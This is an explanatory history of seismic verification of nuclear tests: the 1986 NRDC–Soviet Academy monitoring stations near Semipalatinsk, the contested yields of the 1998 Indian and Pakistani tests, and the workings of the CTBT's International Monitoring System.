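American university seismologists were running instruments in Kazakhstan in 1986, four years before the 1990 protocol gave the US government a right to record Soviet tests from inside the Soviet Union. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sponsored them. On 28 May 1986, the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. The agreement was two hastily typed pages, according to Time's *Public Squabbles, Private Deal*.

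### A one-sided moratorium

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, halted Soviet nuclear tests that August and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, saying that it needed tests to keep its weapons up to date and that nobody could verify a ban. According to *It's Encouraging*, a Los Angeles Times editorial of July 1986, President Carter's negotiators had earlier made progress towards a complete ban, with seismic monitors at ten sites in each country, before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the talks.

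On 24 March 1986 Gorbachev told a few colleagues that the West was leaving Moscow no choice but to resume testing, although the moratorium had already brought "a large political gain" (Gorbachev Foundation, *Small Meeting with M. S. Gorbachev on Leaving the Moratorium*, 1986). But he eventually extended the moratorium to 1 January 1987.

Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Academy, wanted to show that a ban could be verified. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute* (1997), he recalled discussing the idea with Gorbachev and Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, before presenting it at a seminar in Copenhagen. Formal permission came after the seminar.

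Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the NRDC, proposed the joint stations at an Academy workshop in Moscow on 22 May. Six days later Velikhov signed an agreement for the Academy, and Adrian DeWind, the NRDC's chairman, signed for the NRDC. Cochran writes that they then had a month to get started (*The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, 1987). The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and obtained an export licence for the instruments in little more than a week.

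Charles Archambeau, one of the seismologists who disputed the accusation of Soviet cheating, directed the science. To lead the field teams, he recruited Jonathan Berger of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego and James Brune, who in 1963 had compared the surface waves of earthquakes and explosions. Berger told the Los Angeles Times (*Seismology Experts*) that he strongly suspected the Soviet motives were not purely scientific, but that the experiments could be valuable anyway.

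### Who had to agree in Moscow

By Cochran's account, Velikhov had the Soviet government's approval for the basic idea by 28 May. The formal papers came later. On 25 June six senior men sent the Central Committee a memorandum on the project:

- Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister
- Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry
- Filipp Bobkov, of the KGB
- Sergei Sokolov, the defence minister
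- Yefim Slavsky, whose ministry built the nuclear weapons
- Anatoly Aleksandrov, the president of the Academy

The Central Committee accepted their recommendations on 9 July, in the *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986). The Americans had already been in the country for five days, and they set up their first station that day.

Velikhov had to push hard for this project. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) reports that the military strongly opposed it. *The Soviet-American Project on Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018), a Russian history that draws on interviews with participants, says the defence ministry and the weapons ministry both opposed any monitoring agreement with the United States. Yet both ministers signed the June memorandum. The subject was so secret at the time that censors cut articles about the alleged Soviet violations out of Western journals before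 the journals reached Soviet libraries, including articles that defended the Soviet Union.

Accounts differ slightly on what the generals got in return. Hoffman writes that the agreement required the Americans to turn off their instruments if Soviet testing resumed. Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987) reports that the negotiators left this point open but signed a memorandum saying that recording weapons tests was "not necessary to the success of the joint research". In both accounts, nobody had promised the Americans a recording of a Soviet test.

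The Central Committee put Velikhov in charge and ruled that all foreign specialists must come through the Academy. It also ordered its propaganda department to publish an interview with him in *Pravda* and to televise the American scientists at one of the monitoring stations. A week later Velikhov told reporters that the authorities had agreed to let Soviet scientists cooperate with the Americans independently. He said the project was non-governmental because Washington had not proposed joint action, according to The Press' *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site* (1986).

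### Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu

The first station was at Karkaralinsk, and by the end of August the teams had added Bayanaul and Karasu. The three stations formed a triangle around the test site, about 200 km from it according to Cochran and 200 to 300 km according to Amramina and Pilipenko. All three stood on granite that rises several hundred metres above the steppe.

The Americans began with portable equipment, most of it on loan from Scripps. They placed seismometers on the surface and connected them to battery-powered digital recorders. Meanwhile Soviet crews drilled a borehole 70 to 100 m deep at each site, built an instrument vault beside it and brought in power lines. In early 1987 the teams began installing the permanent instruments, including high-frequency sensors for the boreholes. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes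 a system that measured ground motion 250 times a second and recorded waves with frequencies from 100 cycles per second down to one cycle per hour.

Americans worked near Semipalatinsk in rotating pairs. In February 1987 they staffed one station and Soviet scientists staffed the other two. A computer at each station picked out the interesting signals and recorded them on magnetic tape, which cut the flow of data from about 6,000 bytes a second to an average of 75 to 225. The tapes went to a shared centre at Karkaralinsk, so both sides had the data. Berger and colleagues also planned telephone links to carry the records from Bayanaul and Karasu to Karkaralinsk through a computing institute in Moscow. These arrangements were good enough for research between colleagues, but a treaty network would have needed a way to show that nobody had altered the records in transit, and the project's stated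 aims did not include this.

### Sealed instruments

In December 1986 the draft *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee Resolution* (1986) gave the defence ministry and the military-industrial commission a week to propose a programme of tests for 1987. The following February, a few days before the first test, Soviet officials told the Americans to switch off their equipment for at least three days. The week before, Cochran had spoken to Gorbachev and to Anatoly Dobrynin, a Communist Party secretary, about letting the instruments run, but did not get permission. Jacob Scherr, an NRDC lawyer quoted in Associated Press' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*, was not surprised, since Soviet officials had warned the group early on that it would have to shut down for tests.

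The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987. From then on, a military official flew to each station a few days before every test and sealed the instruments, and an official returned the day after the test to let the scientists restart them. But getting staff back to the three remote sites was hard, and the stations were off for about half of the first two months.

Cochran argued that switching off the stations during announced tests did little harm, because the project was meant to show that scientists could verify the absence of secret tests, and under a ban there would be no announced tests. That argument is reasonable for a complete ban, but the shutdowns also kept the stations from measuring the yield of any Soviet weapon test, which was the subject of the main American accusation. As an unexpected benefit, the shutdowns gave a private American group formal notice of Soviet tests,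 which the Soviet Union had never before announced in advance.

### The American side of the bargain

The matching stations in the United States took much longer to set up. In September 1986 the NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to help choose the sites. The State Department delayed their visas until after they had been due to leave. It then said they could visit the sites only if they first went to the Nevada Test Site to watch a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the cable method that the administration wanted Moscow to accept.

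The Soviet government refused because it regarded CORRTEX as irrelevant to a complete ban and did not want to renegotiate a treaty that both sides had already signed. Cochran told the Associated Press (1986) that US officials had also said the visitors could not see the sites because they did not represent their government. That reason seems inconsistent with insisting that they attend a demonstration intended for their government.

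The Soviet seismologists came in November on seven-day visas. They chose the sites remotely from San Diego, using slides, rock samples and geological maps. When the NRDC invited three of them back for two months in early 1987, the Reagan administration set the same terms.

| | Kazakhstan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul, Karasu | Deep Springs (California), Nelson and Troy Canyon (Nevada) |
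| First instruments | July to August 1986 | February 1987 |
| Full network running | Spring 1987 | Early 1988 |
| Foreign scientists in 1986–87 | Rotating pairs near the test site | Short visit to San Diego |
| Main obstacle | Shutdown during Soviet tests | Visa conditions |

Cochran called it "appalling" that Americans were freer to do this research in the Soviet Union than Soviet scientists were in the United States. But the administration did not block the project altogether. It had approved the export of the instruments, and the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) mentions "quiet encouragement and assistance" from within the executive branch, even while Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, criticised the project in public. Soviet engineers eventually reached California and installed a Soviet-built recording system at Deep Springs.

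### What the instruments recorded

The teams first measured the background noise. *Studies of High-Frequency Seismic Noise in Eastern Kazakhstan* (Nersesov, Gokhberg and colleagues, 1988) reports that the three sites were about as quiet as a set of American research stations built for test monitoring. But ground motion was three to ten times larger than at Lajitas in Texas, an exceptionally quiet site.

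Instruments in the boreholes picked up less background noise. At two of the sites, in calm weather, the ground moved about a third as much at the bottom of the hole as at the surface at frequencies above 20 cycles per second, and wind made the difference larger. Karasu stood on exposed ground and was much noisier. Its surface instruments picked up about six to ten times as much motion as those in its borehole.

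The scientists also wanted to know how far high-frequency waves travel. A cavity muffles an explosion less at high frequencies than at low ones, so these waves could help detect a decoupled test, one set off in a cavity to hide it. In 1986 Archambeau and two colleagues had argued that 40 high-frequency stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a 1 kt limit even for tests in cavities. Their model assumed quiet sites and rock that carries waves of 30 to 40 cycles per second over long distances.

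In the first week of September 1987, the two teams tested this with three buried chemical explosions, of 10, 20 and 10 tons. *High-frequency seismic observations in eastern Kazakhstan, USSR* (Given, Tarasov and colleagues, 1990) analyzes recordings made 156 to 637 km away. The P waves were up to 400 times as strong as the noise, and the Lg waves up to 200 times. About 250 km from the source, both were twice the noise level at 50 cycles per second. At the greatest distances, the Lg waves fell to twice the noise level at about 14 cycles per second.

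Waves from an earthquake south of New Zealand arrived about a minute before those from one of the explosions, and some of the people watching thought the charge had gone off early. Holly Eissler, a seismologist from San Diego, recognised from the trace alone that the first waves came from a distant earthquake. The explosion's waves had a much higher frequency.

Archambeau concluded that a decoupled 1 kt test near the Soviet site would be detectable well beyond 1,000 km, over an area of more than 3 million square kilometres. The area is simply that of a circle with a radius of 1,000 km:

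π × 1,000² ≈ 3.14 million km²

This was an extrapolation, since the farthest recording came from under 650 km. It also assumed that the chemical explosions adequately represented a muffled nuclear one. By the formula for Semipalatinsk, a 1 kt explosion has a magnitude (mb) of about 4.45, and a cavity that shrinks the waves 70-fold would lower that to about 2.6. Given and colleagues put the magnitude of a 10-ton shot between 2.8 and 3.3, depending on the method. The two scales are not identical, but the comparison suggests that the shots produced waves between 1.6 and 5 times as large as those of a fully muffled 1 kt test. This difference would hardly have mattered at the best-placed station, where a signal five times weaker would still have been 80 times the noise, but it matters more for claims about 1,000 km.

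A similar experiment in Nevada recorded far weaker signals relative to the noise. The noise was about the same in both places, so the difference came mostly from how well the rock carried the waves. This made Kazakhstan easier to monitor, but results from three stations on old granite might not hold for the rest of the Soviet Union, parts of which have younger and more broken crust.

Amramina and Pilipenko report that the three stations could detect explosions at the test site from about 0.01 kt (10 tons) and locate them to within 3 to 5 km. Because the stations could also record American tests in Nevada, they produced the first unclassified measurements of how P waves weaken between the two test areas. Those records supported the seismologists who said that Washington had overestimated Soviet yields. But the participants whom Amramina and Pilipenko interviewed said that specialists on both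 sides had already known most of this, and that the project was valuable because it showed the results to the public.

### Publicity and proof

The *Los Angeles Times* welcomed the project in an editorial but said it "hardly proves" that verification was no obstacle to a treaty. The Soviet Union had only paused testing and had not committed to letting the Americans stay when it resumed. Tolerating a few foreign seismographs was also much easier than letting inspectors visit the site of a suspicious event, which Soviet governments had resisted since 1958.

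Soviet documents support the critics' claim about publicity, since the Central Committee ordered the propaganda in the same document that approved the science. The critics also had a point about compliance. Stations around a known test site are best placed to detect a test there, but a state that wanted to cheat on a ban would probably test somewhere else. The original three stations could not have shown how well a network would cover the whole country.

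Still, the publicity required the Soviet military to admit foreigners to a closed region and warn them of each test. The *Los Angeles Times* wrote that it was "just possible" that Gorbachev was getting his own military used to the idea of inspections. That reading seems more plausible now, because the Soviet Union accepted on-site measurement in 1988.

### How much did it change?

On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests during 1987. This was the first binding moratorium the House had passed. The NRDC wrote that several key moderates, including Les Aspin, had seen the project as a sign that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing, and that this "led to" the vote. The timing fits, but the NRDC was not a neutral judge of its own influence. House and Senate negotiators dropped the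 measure that autumn.

The project's effect on the two governments is harder to judge. In September 1987 they agreed to begin talks in stages, first on verifying the existing treaties, then on lower limits and eventually on ending all tests. Physics Today said only that the project "may have helped". It probably helped Soviet officials imagine Americans with instruments near Semipalatinsk, and so made the official joint experiment of 1988 easier to arrange. But the plan for that experiment did not come from the project. President Reagan had invited Soviet experts to Nevada in April 1986, before Cochran made his proposal, and the official experiment was built around CORRTEX, which Velikhov's colleagues had called impractical for monitoring another country's tests.

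The project is linked more directly to later permanent stations. Berger and colleagues had built the Kazakh stations to the specifications of the planned Global Seismographic Network, so the project tried out that network's design on Soviet soil. In June 1987 the NRDC and the Academy signed a second agreement, for five stations more than 1,000 km from the test site. Soviet staff would run them, with American help on request, and both sides would receive all the data. Soviet officials were willing to let instruments at that distance record Soviet nuclear tests.

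## What did seismology show about the 1998 Indian and Pakistani tests?

In May 1998 India announced five nuclear explosions and Pakistan announced six. Seismologists in other countries concluded that both governments had exaggerated the yields. The argument over India's tests lasted more than a decade. It was mostly about how to convert seismic magnitude to kilotons at a site that outsiders had never calibrated, as was the 1980s dispute over US accusations that the Soviet Union was testing larger weapons than it admitted.

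Neither country had signed the CTBT, and the treaty's monitoring network was still under construction. *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998) reports that 62 stations sending data to the network's prototype data centre still recorded the Indian event of 11 May. The event was clearly an explosion. *The May 18, 1998 Indian Nuclear Test Seismograms at station NIL* (Walter, Rodgers and colleagues, 2005; the title gets the date wrong) compares the explosion's record at Nilore, in Pakistan, with records of a 1995 earthquake about 110 km north of the test site. The explosion had much stronger P waves relative to its S waves than the earthquake did.

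| Date | Official claim | Measured mb | Independent estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May | India: 3 devices of 43, 12 and 0.2 kt | 5.0 to 5.2 | About 12 kt in all (range 5 to 25) |
| 13 May | India: 2 devices of 0.5 and 0.3 kt | No signal; below about 2.4 | Probably under 0.1 kt |
| 28 May | Pakistan: 5 devices, 40 to 45 kt in all | 4.6 to 4.8 | 9 to 12 kt in all |
| 30 May | Pakistan: 1 device of 15 to 18 kt | 4.3 | 4 to 6 kt |

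The table's estimates for the Indian tests come from van der Vink and colleagues. Those for the Pakistani tests come from Terry Wallace, a seismologist at the University of Arizona, as the Indian magazine Frontline reported them in 1998.

Some early yield estimates for 11 May were closer to India's claim. In June Physics World reported an outside estimate of 30 to 60 kt, and in July Physics Today (1998) reported that the US weapons laboratories estimated 15 to 25 kt. The USGS at first gave the event a magnitude of 5.4, then lowered it to 5.2 as more data arrived.

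### One magnitude, two yields

The measured mb of 5.2 gives a yield of 10 kt with the formula for Semipalatinsk (log Y = (5.2 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 1.0) and 38 kt with the formula for Nevada (log Y = (5.2 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 1.58). India's claimed total of about 55 kt would have produced an mb of about 5.8 at a site like Semipalatinsk, with P waves nearly four times as large as those recorded. At a site like Nevada, it would have produced an mb of 5.3, close to the measured value.

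Seismologists need to know how well the mantle under Pokhran, the Indian test site in the Rajasthan desert, transmits P waves to choose between the formulas. Van der Vink and colleagues write that earthquake recordings show the region transmits them well, which favours the Semipalatinsk formula. Barker, Clark and colleagues (1998), a group of 19 seismologists including Wallace and Paul Richards, relied on the spectrum of the P waves in *Monitoring Nuclear Tests*. The spectrum is the waves' strength at each frequency, and it shows whether they lost high frequencies in a hot mantle. The Indian spectrum, averaged over about 20 stations, closely resembled those from Semipalatinsk and did not match Nevada's. Barker and colleagues put the yield at 9 to 16 kt.

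S.K. Sikka disputed this for years. He led the seismic work at India's Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC), which had designed the devices. *On Yields of May 11, 1998 Indian explosions by network averaged teleseismic* (Sikka, 2009) laid the same Indian spectrum over those of two explosions in granite, the French Rubis test in the Sahara (57 kt) and Piledriver in Nevada (62 kt). The curves looked alike. The larger Indian device had also been in granite, so Sikka concluded that the Indian yield was near 60 kt.

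The comparison weakens Barker's argument, because it shows that explosions at different sites can have similar spectra. But a spectrum that fits both interpretations does not favour 60 kt either. Frontline's *Spectral defence* (2009), which is sympathetic to Sikka, concedes that the Indian curve looks closer to the Semipalatinsk curve than to the Nevada one in Barker's original plot. Sikka's formula for granite also falls short of the claim:

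mb = 3.93 + 0.89 log₁₀(Y)

At mb 5.2 this gives only 27 kt. To get close to 60 kt, BARC also needed a larger magnitude.

### Did the explosions cancel each other out?

BARC argued for a larger magnitude on the grounds that India had fired its two main devices simultaneously, in shafts about 1 km apart on an east-west line. Waves from the two explosions would reach stations to the north together and add up. At stations to the east or west, one set would arrive slightly later and partly cancel the other. Sikka, Roy and colleagues (1998) corrected for this in *Update on the yield of May 11-13, 1998 Nuclear Detonations at Pokhran* and raised the average magnitude to 5.39.

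A calculation suggests that the correction is too large. If two equal waves of period T arrive a time τ apart, their combined height is cos(πτ/T) times what it would be if they arrived together. Waves bound for distant stations leave the source steeply downwards, so most of the horizontal distance between the shafts makes no difference to their travel time. At a station 5,000 km away the delay is only about 0.07 seconds, which lowers the magnitude measured from one-second waves by about 0.01, and by even less if the explosions were unequal in size. A delay of 0.2 seconds, roughly the time P waves take to cross 1 km of surface rock, would reduce the height of the same waves by 19 per cent, or 0.09 magnitude units.

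However, the records do show a pattern like the one BARC described. *The yields of the Indian nuclear tests of 1998 and their relevance* (Douglas, 2001), a British reply to BARC, compares the 1998 event with India's only earlier test, in 1974, at twelve stations that recorded both. Carey Sublette, who compiles an online archive on nuclear weapons, sorted these stations by direction in *What Are the Real Yields of India's Test?* (2001). The 1998 magnitude was on average 0.55 units larger than the 1974 magnitude at the four stations closest to due north, and about 0.28 units larger at the other eight. Three of the four are in Alaska and northern Canada, so something else about that region may explain the difference. Wallace found no such pattern in the USGS data, but Sikka and colleagues replied that few of the USGS stations lay to the north.

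### The 1974 test as a yardstick

Comparing two explosions at the same site avoids the question of which formula to use, because the mantle affects both in the same way. But the comparison requires knowing the true yield of the earlier explosion. India's official figure for the 1974 test was 12 to 13 kt, but P.K. Iyengar, who had been second in command of that test, later put it at 8 to 10 kt. Van der Vink and colleagues estimated about 5 kt.

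Douglas averaged all twelve stations and found a difference of 0.37 units. With a slope of 0.75, that difference makes the 1998 yield 3.1 times the 1974 yield. BARC used eight stations, applied its interference correction, and got a difference of 0.5 units and a ratio of 4.45.

| Yield of the 1974 test | 1998 total with Douglas's ratio | 1998 total with BARC's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 13 kt | 40 kt | 58 kt |
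| 8 kt | 25 kt | 36 kt |
| 5 kt | 16 kt | 22 kt |

India's claim therefore depends on both the official 1974 yield and the higher ratio. BARC had some independent support for its ratio. *The recent Indian nuclear tests* (Sikka, Nair and colleagues, 2000) compared Lg waves at an array in southern India and found a ratio of 4.83. The 1974 yield is harder to defend. Sublette compared the crater with those of American explosions at similar depths and concluded that 13 kt at 107 m would almost certainly have thrown debris out of the ground, whereas about 8 kt fits the photographs.

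Surface waves could have helped because they largely bypass the mantle, but BARC used them to calculate a yield of 58 kt and Douglas used them to calculate 15 to 20 kt. The estimates differed partly because Douglas considered the USGS surface-wave magnitude unreliable. *Body-wave magnitude bias between Pokhran and eastern Kazakh nuclear test sites* (Sikka, Roy and Basu, 2002), a BARC paper that also relies on surface waves, argues that an explosion at Pokhran has an mb about 0.4 units lower than one of equal yield at Semipalatinsk.

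The surface waves were poor evidence for either side. Walter and colleagues found that the Rayleigh waves at Nilore were upside down, as if the ground had collapsed inward. Their preferred explanation is that the explosion released stress already stored in the rock, and that this release, equivalent to an earthquake of about magnitude 4.0, dominated the Rayleigh waves. If so, the height of those waves is a poor measure of the bomb's yield.

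### Evidence from the site

BARC scientists also drilled into the rock around the thermonuclear device and measured the radioactive products, which no outsider could do. They estimated a yield of 50 ± 10 kt and found manganese-54 and sodium-22, which the fast neutrons from fusion produce. Radiochemistry is usually the most accurate way to measure a yield, but the standard method compares the fission products in a sample with the unburnt fuel and requires knowledge of the weapon's design. BARC instead estimated the total radioactivity by assuming it was spread evenly through a cavity 40 m in radius. Sublette points out that the drilling had reached only 32 m from the centre, and that a radius of 32 m would reduce the estimate to about 32 kt.

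The isotopes are good evidence that some fusion took place, but not that the device reached its full yield, because a partly burnt second stage would also produce them. BARC also cited ground-motion readings from near the shafts, but Sublette notes that the published graph had no scale on its acceleration axis.

In August 2009 K. Santhanam, who had led the 1998 project for India's Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), said publicly that the thermonuclear device had fallen well short of its claimed yield. The following month, he and Ashok Parthasarathi, a former government science adviser, wrote in *Pokhran-II thermonuclear test, a failure* (Santhanam 2009) that the fusion stage had failed. DRDO had placed seismic sensors up to 2.5 km from the shafts, and in 1998 it had told the government that the yield was considerably lower than BARC predicted. By Santhanam's account, the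 national security adviser settled the matter with a voice vote at a meeting that included the heads of the armed services.

Santhanam also cited the surface damage. The fission bomb left a crater 25 m across, and he expected a successful thermonuclear test to leave one of almost 70 m. The thermonuclear device left no real crater, and the winch frame over its shaft was still standing.

Anil Kakodkar, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, and R. Chidambaram, who held the post in 1998, rejected all this at a press conference reported by The Hindu. They put the yields at 45 kt for the thermonuclear device and 15 kt for the fission device. They said specialists from both organisations had agreed to discard DRDO's readings because of anomalies. They attributed the missing crater to the two devices having been in different rock. The Indian government later told parliament that the commission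 had re-examined the matter and confirmed a yield of 50 ± 10 kt for the thermonuclear device.

The missing crater is weak evidence, because a deeply buried explosion in granite may not leave one. Frontline gives the depth as about 230 m. Sublette thought a crater likely for 43 kt at 200 m but not necessarily at 250 m. Santhanam's figures also conflict with the lowest outside estimates, because he put the fission device alone at 25 kt, the top of van der Vink's range for all three devices together.

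Everyone in this dispute had a stake in the outcome. Horner's *Indian Scientist Triggers Debate on Testing* reports that Santhanam wanted India to stay out of the CTBT. A failed test was an argument for more testing. BARC was defending its own weapon, on which India's claim to a credible deterrent partly depended. Many of the foreign seismologists wanted the treaty to succeed and had reason to show that its network worked. Arms Control Wonk's *India's H Bomb Revisited* (2009) cites press reports that analysts at the Livermore weapons laboratory had also concluded that the second stage failed to ignite.

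The total for 11 May was probably between 10 and 40 kt. Seismologists could show from open records alone that India's figure required a series of favourable assumptions. They could not determine the true yield, because Pokhran has had no equivalent of the 1988 joint experiment at Semipalatinsk. India said it had also measured the test with a CORRTEX-type cable, according to Sublette, but did not release the result.

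### The explosions nobody recorded

India said it fired two more devices on 13 May, at 06:51 GMT, with a combined yield of 0.8 kt. No foreign station reported a signal. The open Kyrgyz network, about 1,700 km away, had recorded the 11 May test but recorded nothing two days later, according to UC San Diego's *1998 India underground nuclear tests*.

Norwegian seismologists calculated how large an explosion at Pokhran could have escaped notice on 13 May (Kvaerna, 1998, *Monitoring of the Indian underground nuclear tests of May 1998*). They used the records of 11 May to learn how strongly each station responds to an explosion there. From the background noise at each moment on 13 May, they then set an upper limit, with 90 per cent confidence, on the magnitude of any explosion at the site. The limit was 2.4 using the Nilore station, about 740 km away, and 2.9 using only distant stations. An explosion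 would have needed a magnitude of about 3.5 for three stations to detect it in the ordinary way.

Frontline gives BARC's own formula for Pokhran as mb = 4.04 + 0.77 log₁₀(Y). It predicts a magnitude of about 4.0 for 0.8 kt, so the waves should have been nearly 40 times larger than the Norwegian limit. India's use of a sand dune for the explosions might explain this difference, but the sand would have had to muffle them about half as well as a purpose-built cavity.

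Van der Vink and colleagues estimated that any explosion above about 10 tons should have been detectable at Nilore, or above about 100 tons if the ground muffled the signal. Barker and colleagues gave limits of 30 tons in ordinary rock and 300 tons in a dune. Sikka and colleagues replied that these limits scale with the yield of the 11 May test. If that yield was 60 kt, the limit would rise to between 0.1 and 1 kt, and the claimed yields might just be consistent with it.

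*India and Pakistan lied about nuclear tests* (Physics World, 1998) reported that India had exploded three devices, not five. That claim goes further than the seismic evidence, which only sets an upper limit on the size of the explosions. BARC later published radiation measurements from boreholes at the sites (Attarde, Shukla and colleagues, 1999, *FISSION SIGNATURES OF TESTS ON SUB-KILOTON DEVICES*) and released a photograph of a small crater in a dune. India most likely did fire the other two devices, and they yielded much less than 0.8 kt.

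### Nilore goes quiet

The Nilore station, which did the most to undermine India's claim for 13 May, was in Pakistan, India's main rival. It was part of the Global Seismographic Network. The University of California, San Diego, had installed it, and it operated in cooperation with a Pakistani nuclear centre. Anyone could follow its data on the internet in near real time. On 11 May its P-wave signal was 937 times the noise, the clearest of the eleven stations in the Norwegian study.

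On 28 May, data from the Nilore seismic station stopped two hours before Pakistan's first test. Van der Vink and colleagues treat the interruption as advance notice of the test. Sixty-five other stations still recorded the explosions. Two days later, 51 stations recorded the second test, even though a magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck Afghanistan at around the same time. Without data from Nilore, however, a very small Pakistani test would have been harder to detect.

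Pakistan's claimed yields fit the records even less well than India's. The Nevada formula, which gives higher yields than the Semipalatinsk formula, predicts a magnitude of 5.2 for 40 kt. Van der Vink and colleagues give 4.6 for the event of 28 May, and UC San Diego's *1998 Pakistan underground nuclear tests* reports that the Kyrgyz network measured 4.8. Under the Nevada formula, those magnitudes correspond to 7 and 12 kt. The Semipalatinsk formula would give no more than 3 kt, so the outside estimates of about 10 kt assume that the ground under Pakistan's site weakens the waves considerably. Outsiders were even less able to check that assumption than at Pokhran, because Pakistan had no earlier test to compare with.

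## How does the International Monitoring System work?

The International Monitoring System (IMS) is the network of 321 monitoring stations planned under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). The treaty is not in force, but most of the network is already working and sends its data to Vienna. If the treaty entered into force, it would require host countries to keep their stations running. Pakistan had no such treaty obligation for its Nilore station during its 1998 tests.

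### The Group of Scientific Experts

Seismologists designed much of the system before governments had a treaty to verify. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), this work began with two young Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson. After an expert meeting in Geneva in July 1973, they decided that occasional meetings would achieve nothing and that the work needed a permanent group with a political mandate. On 22 July 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference created the Group of Scientific Experts, which first met that August. Soviet experts missed the first session but had joined by August 1977.

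North and Stead's *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* explains that the group needed unanimous agreement on every report, data format and test procedure. This was slow, but it meant that no participating government could later complain that a rival had written the rules. Political disagreements still arose, and the Conference on Disarmament (1986) recorded that some delegations wanted to link the group's work to progress on a treaty, while others thought a technical body should not be involved in this.

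At first the experts planned to exchange mainly measurements. An analyst at each station would read the arrival time, size and period of each wave off the seismogram and send the numbers by telex. Data centres would request the full waveform only for events of special interest.

The first trial, from 15 October to 14 December 1984, tested whether the world's weather services could carry these numbers on their telecommunications network. Seventy-five stations in 37 countries took part, with data centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. Only 74 per cent of the messages reached the centres at the first attempt, and 83 per cent after the centres asked again for missing ones, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986). The rate was 96 per cent for Europe and 40 per cent for Peru. Poor organisation,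 such as wrong message headings and late notice to the weather services, probably caused more losses than faulty equipment. Measuring every signal by hand was also a heavy burden, and one Antarctic station monitored 1,044 eruptions of Mount Erebus during the trial.

In the second trial, from 22 April to 9 June 1991, countries also exchanged waveforms, and Canberra became a fourth data centre. Sixty stations in 34 countries supplied about 500 megabytes in six weeks. Vienna now receives about 70 times that amount every day. The four centres compared their results daily, but only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins had been reported by all four, according to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). More than half of the wave arrivals that countries reported did not match any event. Reconciling the four centres' results was so complicated that the experts decided to have a single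 centre.

The third trial began full operation on 1 January 1995, with a prototype data centre in Arlington, Virginia. North and Stead write that rapid political change had by then removed long-standing objections to sending continuous waveforms in real time. The centre could therefore search the records for signals itself instead of relying on what each country chose to report. In May 1996, two teams of analysts processed the same data independently. They disagreed mainly about events near the smallest size the network could detect, a great improvement on 1991.

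Sixty countries contributed to the trial in some way. The Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996) concluded that a single centre could do the work. But only 32 of the 50 primary stations and 38 of the 120 auxiliary stations planned for the treaty were taking part, so coverage was very uneven. The trial also had no procedures for authenticating the data, and the experts recommended adding them. The negotiators who finished the CTBT that year could base its network on one that was already running. The data centre in Vienna took over on 20 February 2000.

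### Stations and laboratories

| Type of facility | Number planned | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 50 | Send ground-motion records continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 120 | Send ground-motion records when Vienna requests them |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | Record sound travelling through the ocean |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | Record very low-pitched sound in the air |
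| Radionuclide stations | 80 | Collect radioactive particles and, at half of them, xenon gas |
| Radionuclide laboratories | 16 | Re-examine samples from the radionuclide stations |

These add up to 337 facilities. By February 2026 the CTBTO had certified 307 of them as meeting its technical standards (CTBTO, 2026). It certified another on 5 October, an infrasound station on the Antarctic Peninsula. Engineers shipped in about 8 tons of equipment and crossed the Drake Passage in a sailing boat to install the station (University of Alaska Fairbanks, *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*).

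Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough for the world's oceans because sound travels so far in water. But CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* announced that the network had full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time only after repairs to a station in the Indian Ocean. Infrasound stations listen mainly for explosions in the atmosphere. Radionuclide stations are needed because seismic, underwater and airborne waves can show that there was an explosion but not that it was nuclear. Fission produces radioactive isotopes of xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything and can seep out of the ground through cracks. Computer models of the wind help analysts work out where the gas may have come from.

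### From the ground to the bulletin

A P wave from the North Korean test site takes a little under seven minutes to reach the array at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 3,800 km away. The array's seismometers turn the ground's motion into a changing voltage. A digitiser measures the voltage many times a second and adds the exact time to the readings.

Before the data leave the station, a device adds a digital signature. It first reduces a block of data to a short number called a hash, then uses a secret "private key" to turn the hash into a signature:

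hash = H(data)

signature = S(hash, private key)

Changing even one reading in the block produces a different hash. The data centre in Vienna has a matching "public key", which can check a signature but cannot create one. If someone alters the data on the way, the signature check fails.

The host country can read everything the station sends, so it can make sure that the equipment is not also being used for spying. If the station and the data centre in Vienna shared a single secret key, anyone who could check the data could also forge them, and an accused state could claim that the centre had invented the evidence. With a public key, the centre can show other governments that the data came from the station, but it cannot forge any itself.

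The signed data travel to Vienna, often by satellite, either directly or through the host country's national data centre. Computers there look for signals, work out what kind of wave each one is and group together signals that appear to come from the same event. They produce three successive lists of events, adding later data and records from auxiliary stations.

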